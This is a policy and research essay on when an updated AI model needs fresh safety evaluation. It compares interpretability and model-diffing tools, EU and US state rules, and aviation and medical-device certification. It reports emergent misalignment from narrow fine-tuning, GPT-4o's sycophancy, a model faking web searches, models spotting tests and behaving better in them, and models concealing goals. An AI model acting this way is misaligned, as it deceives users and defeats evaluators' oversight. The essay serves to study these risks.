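These cases show that a small change in weights does not always mean a small change in behaviour. A model's scores for the next word vary continuously with its weights, so a small enough change in weights makes only a small difference to the scores. But a developer has no practical way to calculate how small is enough, and small differences add up over a long answer. If two versions have a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing different words at each step, about 63 per cent of their 1,000-word answers will differ somewhere (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Most of those differences would be harmless, but the developer could not tell from the size of the weight change which ones were harmful.

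A further difficulty with editing a single fact is that some other answers should change too. If a developer updates a model with the name of a company's new chief executive, the model's answer about who signs the company's annual report should probably change, but not its account of the former chief executive's education. Which answers should change depends on what the new fact implies, so nobody can work this out by looking at which weights the edit changed. The developer can test only a sample of the answers that should change and of those that shouldn't.

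### Changes that follow a few directions

There is also evidence that the internal effects of fine-tuning can be concentrated. The OpenAI researchers studied their misaligned models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features people can try to interpret. They compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning, a method called *model diffing*, and selected 1,000 of the 2.1 million features. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether doing so caused misalignment.

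Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model examined. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

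Other groups have found similar patterns. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the *attention heads*, components that move information between words, in several misaligned models. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests a diffing method on ten small models fine-tuned to show known behaviours, such as stating false facts or playing a word-guessing game. The method reliably isolated the internal directions responsible for those behaviours.

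A training change confined to a few directions can still affect many behaviours if the model uses those directions on many subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning moved the model's activations in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. That would help explain how training a model on bad car advice can lead it to give bad advice about money.

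*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* examines the 200 features whose activity rose or fell most after the training change. The majority appear unrelated to alignment, and many deal with the structure of a conversation or prompt.

### Interpretability as an impact analysis

An impact analysis in functional safety traces a proposed change through a program before release. The OpenAI method instead works backwards from a known effect. Its researchers already knew that the models had become misaligned and had questions that brought out the behaviour, so they could use the method to identify the features responsible. A developer checking an ordinary update does not know what to look for. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines "side-effect misalignment" as a change outside the explicit aim of the training data,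 which people can observe only by testing the model afterwards.

Some diffing methods search for unknown changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both versions of a model on the same texts and compares the scores they give to each possible next word or word fragment. It then ranks those whose scores changed most, which can reveal what the fine-tuning taught. A simpler method asks another language model to read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved form of this simpler method performed about as well as one using sparse autoencoders. The paper also proposed criteria for judging such methods, because the field had none.

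That result weakens the case for looking inside the model, at least with current tools. But reading the model's answers misses any changed behaviour that the chosen questions don't bring out. Diffing internal features is limited in the same way when it relies on activations, because it can compare only features that are active on the chosen texts.

It is also hard to tell whether a feature found in a fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, in which researchers retrain the autoencoder in stages on different combinations of the old and new models and data. Comparing models with different architectures is harder because their activations may not correspond. Diffing therefore works better for an update to an existing model than for a successor with a different architecture.

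A developer would save more if it could predict side effects before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this with data that looked harmless but shifted a model's preferences. They ran the original model on the training examples and averaged its activations into a single list of numbers, *h*, for each layer. They then asked the model test questions while adding a multiple of *h* to its activations, as a cheap imitation of training. For the panda data, this took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the model named each favourite:

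| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth predicts a rise, but the preference almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on control data with no intended bias reduced the New York preference even further, to 0.8 per cent. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so a developer who did not already know the outcome might predict it less accurately. Still, neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge it detected any of the shifts.

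More encouragingly, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied *steering*, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction without changing its weights. They measured side effects among 67 behaviours in three models and found them common but largely predictable from the unsteered model.

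The effects were often asymmetric, so strengthening one behaviour could alter a second even if strengthening the second did not alter the first. A full table for 67 behaviours therefore needs 4,422 entries (67 × 66) and covers only the behaviours someone thought to include. Training can also alter a model in many places at once, so a method that predicts the effects of steering may not predict the effects of training.

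Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework could help developers find the cause of a side effect and correct the training, but they would first have to decide which traits to measure.

Nobody can yet trace the dependencies inside a language model the way an engineer traces calls and shared data in a well-partitioned program. Two leading research teams no longer make fully explaining how models work their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help safety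 within about 18 months.

Anthropic's new priorities include finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, catching it as it happens and anticipating how training will shape a model. Comparing answers may also become less informative because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what changes between versions could stay hidden. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor its models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

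With tools of this quality, a developer can use a detected difference to choose what to test. For example, if a feature associated with refusals has weakened, the developer should test refusals again. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, because the tool may lack the relevant feature or the texts may not have activated it. In the FAA committee's four categories, most of an updated model's behaviours would start as "undetermined", and finding no difference would rarely be enough to move one to "unaffected".

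## Existing rules on when a new AI model version needs fresh evaluation

No available tool can show a developer exactly which behaviours an update has left unchanged, so the developer must decide by other means when old test results still apply. The EU, California and New York have written rules that affect this decision. The EU's rules are the most detailed and let a developer rely on an earlier model that is at least as risky as the new one. The two US states require developers to publish information about substantially modified models, but leave them to decide what "substantially" means.

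### One model, many versions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. The duties themselves are mandatory, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

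The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on who has these duties treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, produces another version of the same model. The Commission would therefore regard several generations sold under different names as one model if they all came from the same pretraining run.

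This resembles the single type certificate that has covered the Boeing 737 since 1967. But keeping that certificate allowed Boeing to keep following some old rules, whereas an AI developer has to keep assessing the model with up-to-date evaluation methods for as long as it is in use.

Under the European Commission's safety chapter, a signatory completes a full assessment before it first puts a model on the EU market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and reassesses. It explains its decision in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

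A later version needs another full assessment if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The chapter gives several examples of such grounds:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further post-training or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into other products, in materially different ways.
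- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better evaluation methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that remain appropriate.

The last of those grounds goes further than aviation practice. The FAA's industry committee does not want a change to an aircraft to count as significant just because the standard is stricter. Under the code, advances in testing can reopen the assessment of a model that has not changed.

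Each Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. An FDA change control plan instead lists the changes that are permitted.

### Whether small updates count together

The code's criterion is whether the reasoning in the Model Report still holds, so small changes made since that report should count together. Suppose a developer accepted the risk from a model partly because it scored 47 per cent on a test of virology skills, below a limit of 50. If later updates each raise the score by one point, the fourth takes the model past the limit, even though no single update looks important.

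The code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and tools have not changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

The last Model Report is therefore somewhat like the reference type design that aviation authorities have proposed, because later versions can be compared with it. It is a less demanding reference, since each new report replaces it and can reuse parts of the old assessment.

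Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify themselves in a published or confidential framework. They can base these points on criteria such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or new access to tools. A poor result should lead to a deeper assessment. The code's glossary does not define "materially", so two developers could make the same update and reasonably disagree about whether it needs a full assessment.

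### Relying on a model that is at least as risky

A developer can avoid some of the code's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a model might meet this standard for cyberattack risk but not for biological weapons risk.

To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. Second, the developer must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The code assumes this knowledge if the developer built the model itself. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

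The exemption for older models resembles the FDA's acceptance of devices sold before May 1976 as predicates. It also resembles a proven-in-use argument, except that it requires no minimum amount of use. A model released the day before the chapter was published could qualify with almost no operating record, as long as nobody had reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference:

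1. **Risk scenarios.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. **Benchmark scores.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light-weight tests, which cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer can disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
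3. **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

This is close to the 510(k), with the reference model as the predicate. The condition on risk scenarios serves much the same purpose as the FDA's question about whether a new device raises different questions of safety. The main difference is that the FDA judges equivalence itself, while an AI developer makes its own finding and justifies it in its Model Report, without having to wait for the AI Office to agree. If the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late.

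A developer that passes the comparison gains the following exemptions:

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones | Not required |
| Access after release | An adequate number of independent evaluators get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
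| Six-monthly reports | Required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

These exemptions do not cover the developer's own evaluations. The developer may be able to reuse some earlier results under the general rule against duplicating work, but it would have to show that they were still appropriate. The exemptions are therefore narrower than some descriptions suggest. For example, the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, the talk that uses Anthropic's model family as an example, says a developer would have "very few specific things to do" on its smaller models.

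### How much the comparison can show

Benchmark scores are a noisy basis for comparing two models. Suppose the reference model answers 60 per cent of 200 biology questions correctly and the new model answers 58 per cent. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model being about 12 points worse to 8 points better. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate would take about 4,600 questions.

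A strict reading of the condition on scores would create the opposite problem, because a new model could fail it without being more capable than the old one. If two equally capable models took ten independent tests, the new one would have about an even chance of scoring higher on each, and only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher on none. The allowance for a margin of error prevents this, but the developer has to decide how large a margin is negligible. The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows, but gives no figure.

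The comparison is even weaker for propensities. The benchmarks it requires measure capabilities, and a difference in propensities counts only if the developer knows about it, so a developer that never compared the two models' propensities would have nothing to declare. Under the FAA committee's proposal for aircraft, by contrast, an item that might have changed counts as affected until somebody investigates it. The developer's other evaluations might still reveal a change in propensities, but the tests OpenAI required for its GPT-4o update missed the model's sycophancy.

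Because the code has developers compare models one risk at a time, they could apparently use different reference models for different risks. This resembles the split predicates the FDA prohibits. A new model might be weaker than one reference at biology and weaker than another at hacking, yet combine the two skills in a way that neither reference did. The code reduces this danger by requiring the new model's general capabilities to be no higher than those of each reference model used.

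The code is less clear on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, the kind of drift seen in chains of medical devices becomes possible. A reference released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. Elsewhere, the code describes the work that a similarly safe model skips as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. On that wording, a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the assessment and cannot be a reference. A developer could reply that it completed everything the code required for that model. The AI Office could settle the question by requiring every comparison to use a reference model that outside evaluators have tested.

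The code is clearer about what happens when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. Suppose researchers discover that a reference model gives far more help with dangerous pathogens than its developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model for any model that relied on it, or to complete all the work it had skipped. This is stricter than the 510(k), where a clearance can outlast its predicate. But the dependent model can stay on sale during those six months, unless the discovery also means the developer can no longer regard the dependent model's risks as acceptable.

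### When a modifier takes on the developer's duties

When a company fine-tunes a model that someone else developed, the European Commission considers the company to be the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

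According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, the threshold applies only to downstream companies, so it doesn't determine when a developer must re-evaluate its own model. If a developer doubled the compute spent on its own model, it would still have the same model under the guidelines, and whether that model needed a new assessment would depend on the code.

If the modifier does not know how much compute the original training took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For example, if a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and published that number, a modifier could use up to 10²⁶ before crossing the threshold. If the developer kept the number secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the threshold would be 30 times lower.

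A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's reason is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large modification.

The test resembles the FAA's numerical limits, such as 10 per cent for an increase in thrust, with the original model as the fixed point of comparison. But unlike thrust, which is a property of the modified aircraft, compute measures only the effort that went into the modification. A small amount of compute can change a model's behaviour substantially, as when training on sets of 6,000 question-and-answer pairs made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. If each pair contained 500 *tokens* (words or word fragments), one pass through a set would cover 3 million tokens.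 For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, a third of the original compute corresponds to more than 3 trillion tokens, about a million times as many.

The test also does not add up changes by different companies. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original training compute, none crosses the threshold, although together they have used three-quarters.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. It defends compute as a measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines are not binding, and the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. An authority could therefore decide that a company became the provider by making a small but dangerous modification, and a company relying on the numerical test would have little warning.

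The AI Act has another trigger for complete AI systems with high-risk uses, such as software for recruitment or managing infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules for most of these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Operators of systems already in service by then will generally have to comply only if the design later changes significantly. This could give operators a reason to avoid improving old systems, an argument manufacturers have long made about old aircraft. CERRE's June report, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), describes the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification as still in development.

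### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

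The law leaves each large developer to define a substantial modification, and requires it to publish a framework explaining how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". One company could choose a rise in benchmark scores, another an amount of training compute, and a third a change in the product's name. The section also does not specify which earlier version to compare with, or whether to count small changes together.

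The bill does not require fresh tests for every modified version. A large developer summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework allowed it to rely on an earlier model's results, it could say so in the summary. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

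New York's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), are nearly the same. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same phrase, "substantially modified version", and also leaves large developers to explain how they apply it, though they must do so "in detail".

The New York act adds up successive rounds of training only to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross it if the developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ on post-training.

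A version that a company uses only internally does not need a transparency report, because New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers in both states must instead send the authorities summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This matters for new versions because a company may use a model in its own research well before releasing it.

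A definition written by the developer can still have legal force. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company's framework said that any rise of five points on a named test counted as a substantial modification, the attorney general could enforce that threshold. A vague definition would be much harder to enforce, which gives companies a reason to avoid precise ones. A company can also change its definition if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

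The nearest precedent is the FDA's rule for companies that modify their own devices. Like the state laws, it lets the company decide whether a change needs fresh evaluation, but it supplies the test for deciding. Under the state laws, each AI developer writes the test as well as applying it, and chooses whether to compare the new version with an earlier release, a fixed reference or a record of use.

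The state laws could still reveal some reliance on earlier models. A developer that uses the EU's exemption for a similarly safe model does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report in Europe. But if the model is large enough to count as a frontier model in California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment there, including how involved outside evaluators were. A reader could then learn that no outsider had tested the new model, though not necessarily which earlier model the developer had compared it with.

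## Three model updates taken through the three certification routes

Existing AI rules largely leave developers to work out how much of an old evaluation still applies after a particular update. The procedures for aircraft, medical devices and functional safety are more specific, although regulators and engineers wrote them for other products. Applying them to a hypothetical AI assistant can show what they would require.

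Suppose the current version answers questions, drafts text and writes short programs, and has no tools. Its developer has evaluated it for dangerous help with biology and cyberattacks, harmful advice and leaks of private data, and has judged the risks acceptable. The developer is now considering three separate updates:

- an email tool that lets the assistant read a user's inbox and send messages, with the same weights
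- new post-training of the same pretrained model, with more programming tasks and recent user ratings
- a larger base model, pretrained with ten times as much compute and sold under the same name.

### The aviation rule

AI developers have no certification basis, so assume that an authority keeps a list of required evaluations and revises each from time to time.

The developer can describe the email tool completely, and adding it doesn't require a new type certificate, because much of the earlier investigation still stands. But the change is significant because the original evaluators assumed that a person would read the assistant's text before anything happened, and an assistant that sends messages breaks that assumption. Adding a first automatic landing system to an airliner similarly breaks assumptions made in its original certification. The developer would have to meet the latest requirements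 on privacy, fraud and resistance to instructions hidden in incoming mail. An old test of what the model knows about pathogens would remain valid.

If a business customer added the tool instead, the nearest equivalent would be a *supplemental type certificate*, which covers modifications to an aircraft that already has a type certificate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that the certificate covers both the new part and its effect on the original aircraft.

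New post-training is harder to classify. It leaves the model's architecture and pretraining unchanged, so it is a small change by the standard of the FAA's usual examples, which are physical. But almost any earlier finding about the model's behaviour may no longer hold, so the developer would have to repeat most of the tests. That amounts to a substantially complete investigation, and the FAA requires a new type certificate when a change needs one.

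The larger base model needs a new certificate on either reading, whatever its name.

### The 510(k) flowchart

The developer cites the current version as the predicate. It is legally on sale, so all three updates pass step 1.

Step 2 depends on how the developer words the intended use. If the assistant is for "answering questions and drafting text", sending email is a new use and the review ends there. If it is for "general assistance", hardly anything could be a new use. If the reviewers accept the broad wording, all three updates go on to step 4, because they differ technologically from the predicate. There the reviewers decide whether those differences raise different questions of safety.

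The email tool fails at step 4 because reviewers of the old version never had to ask whether a stranger's message could make the assistant forward a user's private mail. New post-training probably passes because the questions are familiar, such as whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests. For the larger model, the answer depends on why reviewers accepted the old one. If they relied on safeguards, they can ask whether the safeguards still work. If they relied on the old model being unable to carry out a cyberattack, the larger model would fail, because they never had to ask whether the old one would carry out an attack if it could.

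Only the retrained assistant reaches step 5, where the reviewers need acceptable test methods. They have no agreed list of the ways a general assistant can fail, so they could refuse clearance, or rely on the available tests and risk missing a fault, as OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The FAA and FDA procedures therefore rank the updates differently. FAA officials consider how far a change's effects spread, so they would reopen part of the evaluation for the email tool and nearly all of it for new post-training. FDA reviewers consider whether the hazards are of a familiar kind, so they would reject the comparison for the email tool but allow it for new post-training.

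### The proven-in-use conditions

The email tool leaves the model's weights as customers have been using them but changes their operational profile, because the model now reads text from strangers and its output goes to a mail server. The old record is evidence, at most, for conversations with the tool off, provided that people use them as before.

The retrained assistant and the larger model are new software, so their failure-free record starts at zero. An assessor could credit them with part of the old version's record only if confident that the new version is no worse, and the side effects of narrow training make that confidence hard to justify. All three updates also fail the requirement that every dangerous failure be recorded, because the developer seldom learns what users did with an answer.

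| Step | Email tool | New post-training | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation:** new type certificate? | No | Yes, unless the developer can show that most behaviour is unchanged | Yes |
| Significant change? | Yes | Not reached | Not reached |
| New evidence needed | Areas the tool affects | Nearly everything | Everything |
| **510(k) step 1:** valid predicate? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Step 2: same intended use? | Only if worded broadly | Yes | Yes, if worded broadly |
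| Step 3: same technology? | No | No | No |
| Step 4: different safety questions? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if safety relied on inability |
| Step 5a: acceptable test methods? | Not reached | Only for known kinds of failure | Not reached |
| Step 5b: equivalent results? | Not reached | Depends on the tests | Not reached |
| **Proven in use:** same item? | Weights only | No | No |
| Same operational profile? | No | Uncertain | Unlikely |
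| Every dangerous failure recorded? | No | No | No |
| **Old evidence that still counts** | Tests of the weights without tools | Very little without retesting | Almost none |

### How well the premises hold

Reusing evidence requires a baseline that met a stated standard, and here the developer chose its own standard. Reuse also requires a complete description of the change. The developer has one for the email tool, but a record of the new post-training would not show which behaviours changed.

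In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about tool use. The rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

They also tried to forecast GPT-5.4's rates by taking real conversations with the earlier model, removing the last reply and having GPT-5.4 write a new one. These forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, but they were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

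The biggest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

**Intended use** is easier to define for a product than for a model. A company that sells an assistant for summarising insurance claims can state its purpose, block other requests and test it on typical claims. The developer of the underlying model can't do this without giving up the generality that customers pay for. The FDA can approve some products with many uses, such as drug-dispensing software, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) argues that this works because people understand and agree on how such products cause harm, which is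 not the case for general-purpose models.

**Greater capability** can undermine earlier safety evidence, as Anthropic's reports show. Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which its risk report on Claude Opus 4 would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, uses what the company calls a continuity argument. Anthropic believed that its earlier models could not reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use. It had seen no warning signs of such goals, so it inferred that its training process tends to produce models without them. It gave this argument less weight than before because the capability gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

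The argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models improve. A clean record is reassuring only if the model could not have concealed a problem, and a more capable model might be able to conceal one. Incidents can also change the conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

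**The operational profile** in the OpenAI study carried over from one version to the next better than one might expect. With a perfect simulation of the real product, the largest error from using old conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. But these were successive versions of a chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in what a model can do. Adding an email tool is such a change, and a much more capable model may attract people with harder tasks. Profiles also change between releases. For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's period of use than between adjacent models, though changes to system instructions may explain part of this.

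### What a billion users can show

OpenAI's models have more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. If a billion people each received ten replies in a week, the developer would observe 10 billion replies, more operating experience than any supplier of temperature sensors could collect in that time. If there were no failures and reporting were perfect, the proven-in-use formula would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10 billion replies, at 95 per cent confidence.

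The figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in rare situations. If one reply in 100 million goes to someone with the skill and intent to carry out a serious attack, the week's record contains only 100 relevant cases. If the developer sees no failures among them, it can conclude only that the model fails in less than about 3 per cent of such cases. If it would notice just one failure in ten, that limit rises to about 30 per cent.

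Simulations have the same weakness. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

More users do not necessarily provide more independent evidence either. Every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same faults, and many people ask about the same news or paste in the same web page. A hostile phrase on a popular page could trigger a fault in thousands of conversations in a day, after months with no sign of it in the record. One copy is also a poor backup for another, as with Ariane 5's two guidance units, which ran the same software and failed from the same error.

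Developers replace versions before slow harms can appear. The OpenAI study drew on four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, less than three months after Fable 5. A few months may be enough to find frequent wrong answers, but not to learn whether years of relying on an assistant weaken a doctor's judgement.

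Some failures go unnoticed even in areas a developer watches closely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes a gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that the company did not notice for eleven months. When a safeguard is meant to both detect and block misuse, a gap can leave misuse unrecorded and make the record look cleaner.

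Outsiders have even less data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. An independent assessor could therefore roughly estimate a model's behaviour from public data, but would need the developer's records for a better estimate. Even the private data was incomplete, because the researchers excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

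### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may respond differently if its input looks like a test, unlike a wing, which bends the same way under the same load whether the load comes from a test or a storm.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but a monitor more often judged that reasoning about being tested had affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

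This matters especially when a developer compares versions. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 4 per cent of test cases and never recognises a test. The new version misbehaves just as often in real use, but it recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its score falls to 1 per cent, which the developer would see as a fourfold improvement.

Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes it is being tested, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models and concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

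More realistic tests help. In the OpenAI simulations, all three measures of test awareness were within 2.6 times their rates in real use. But according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give a model yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test even if the details are convincing.

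The opposite mistake is also dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed several cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude often overlooked or explained away signs that its actions were reaching real systems online. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be careful whenever its actions have real consequences.

### What is easier with AI than with aircraft

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can copy their product exactly, so the model they release need not differ from the one they tested because of manufacturing variation. The test conditions must still match those in the product. In the OpenAI study, the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the real product, even when both used the same model.

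A developer can also rerun all its tests on every model version. OpenAI, for example, can give a new model last month's conversations and compare the replies, whereas an aircraft maker cannot repeat last month's flights with a new wing. Rerunning tests makes it less important to prove in advance that a change has only local effects, at least for behaviour the tests cover.

Rerunning is harder when a model uses tools, because an unreleased assistant should not send real emails. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses in programming tasks. At first, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 per cent of comparisons. When the simulating model had the original transcript, matching code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the share rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance.

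Staged release limits the harm from faults that tests miss. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, then gave it to a small group of customers rather than releasing it generally. If a developer with a billion users gave an update to 1 per cent of them, each receiving ten replies a week, a fault affecting one reply in 100,000 would appear about 1,000 times in the first week. The developer could then stop the rollout before the fault reached the other 99 per cent of users. A fault affecting one reply in a billion would probably not appear that week.

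Developers can also withdraw a new version quickly. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, whereas airlines have until October 2029 to modify existing 737 MAX aircraft. Lee and colleagues distinguish the ability to roll back from a claim of equal safety. A developer can demonstrate by deduction that its rollback controls work, but can only infer from samples that a new version is as safe as the old one. Rollback also cannot undo a fraud or a leak, and a developer that has published its weights cannot recall other people's copies.

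### The debate over borrowing from other regulators

Most published arguments about applying the FDA's methods to AI concern a model's first approval, but several are also relevant to updates. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, recommends requiring approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. Developers would have to prove their models are safe, and regulators would learn from the evidence. The institute also recommends that developers document planned and foreseeable modifications, as in an FDA change control plan. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges serious consideration of approval for the most advanced models, but only after governments have taken several preparatory steps.

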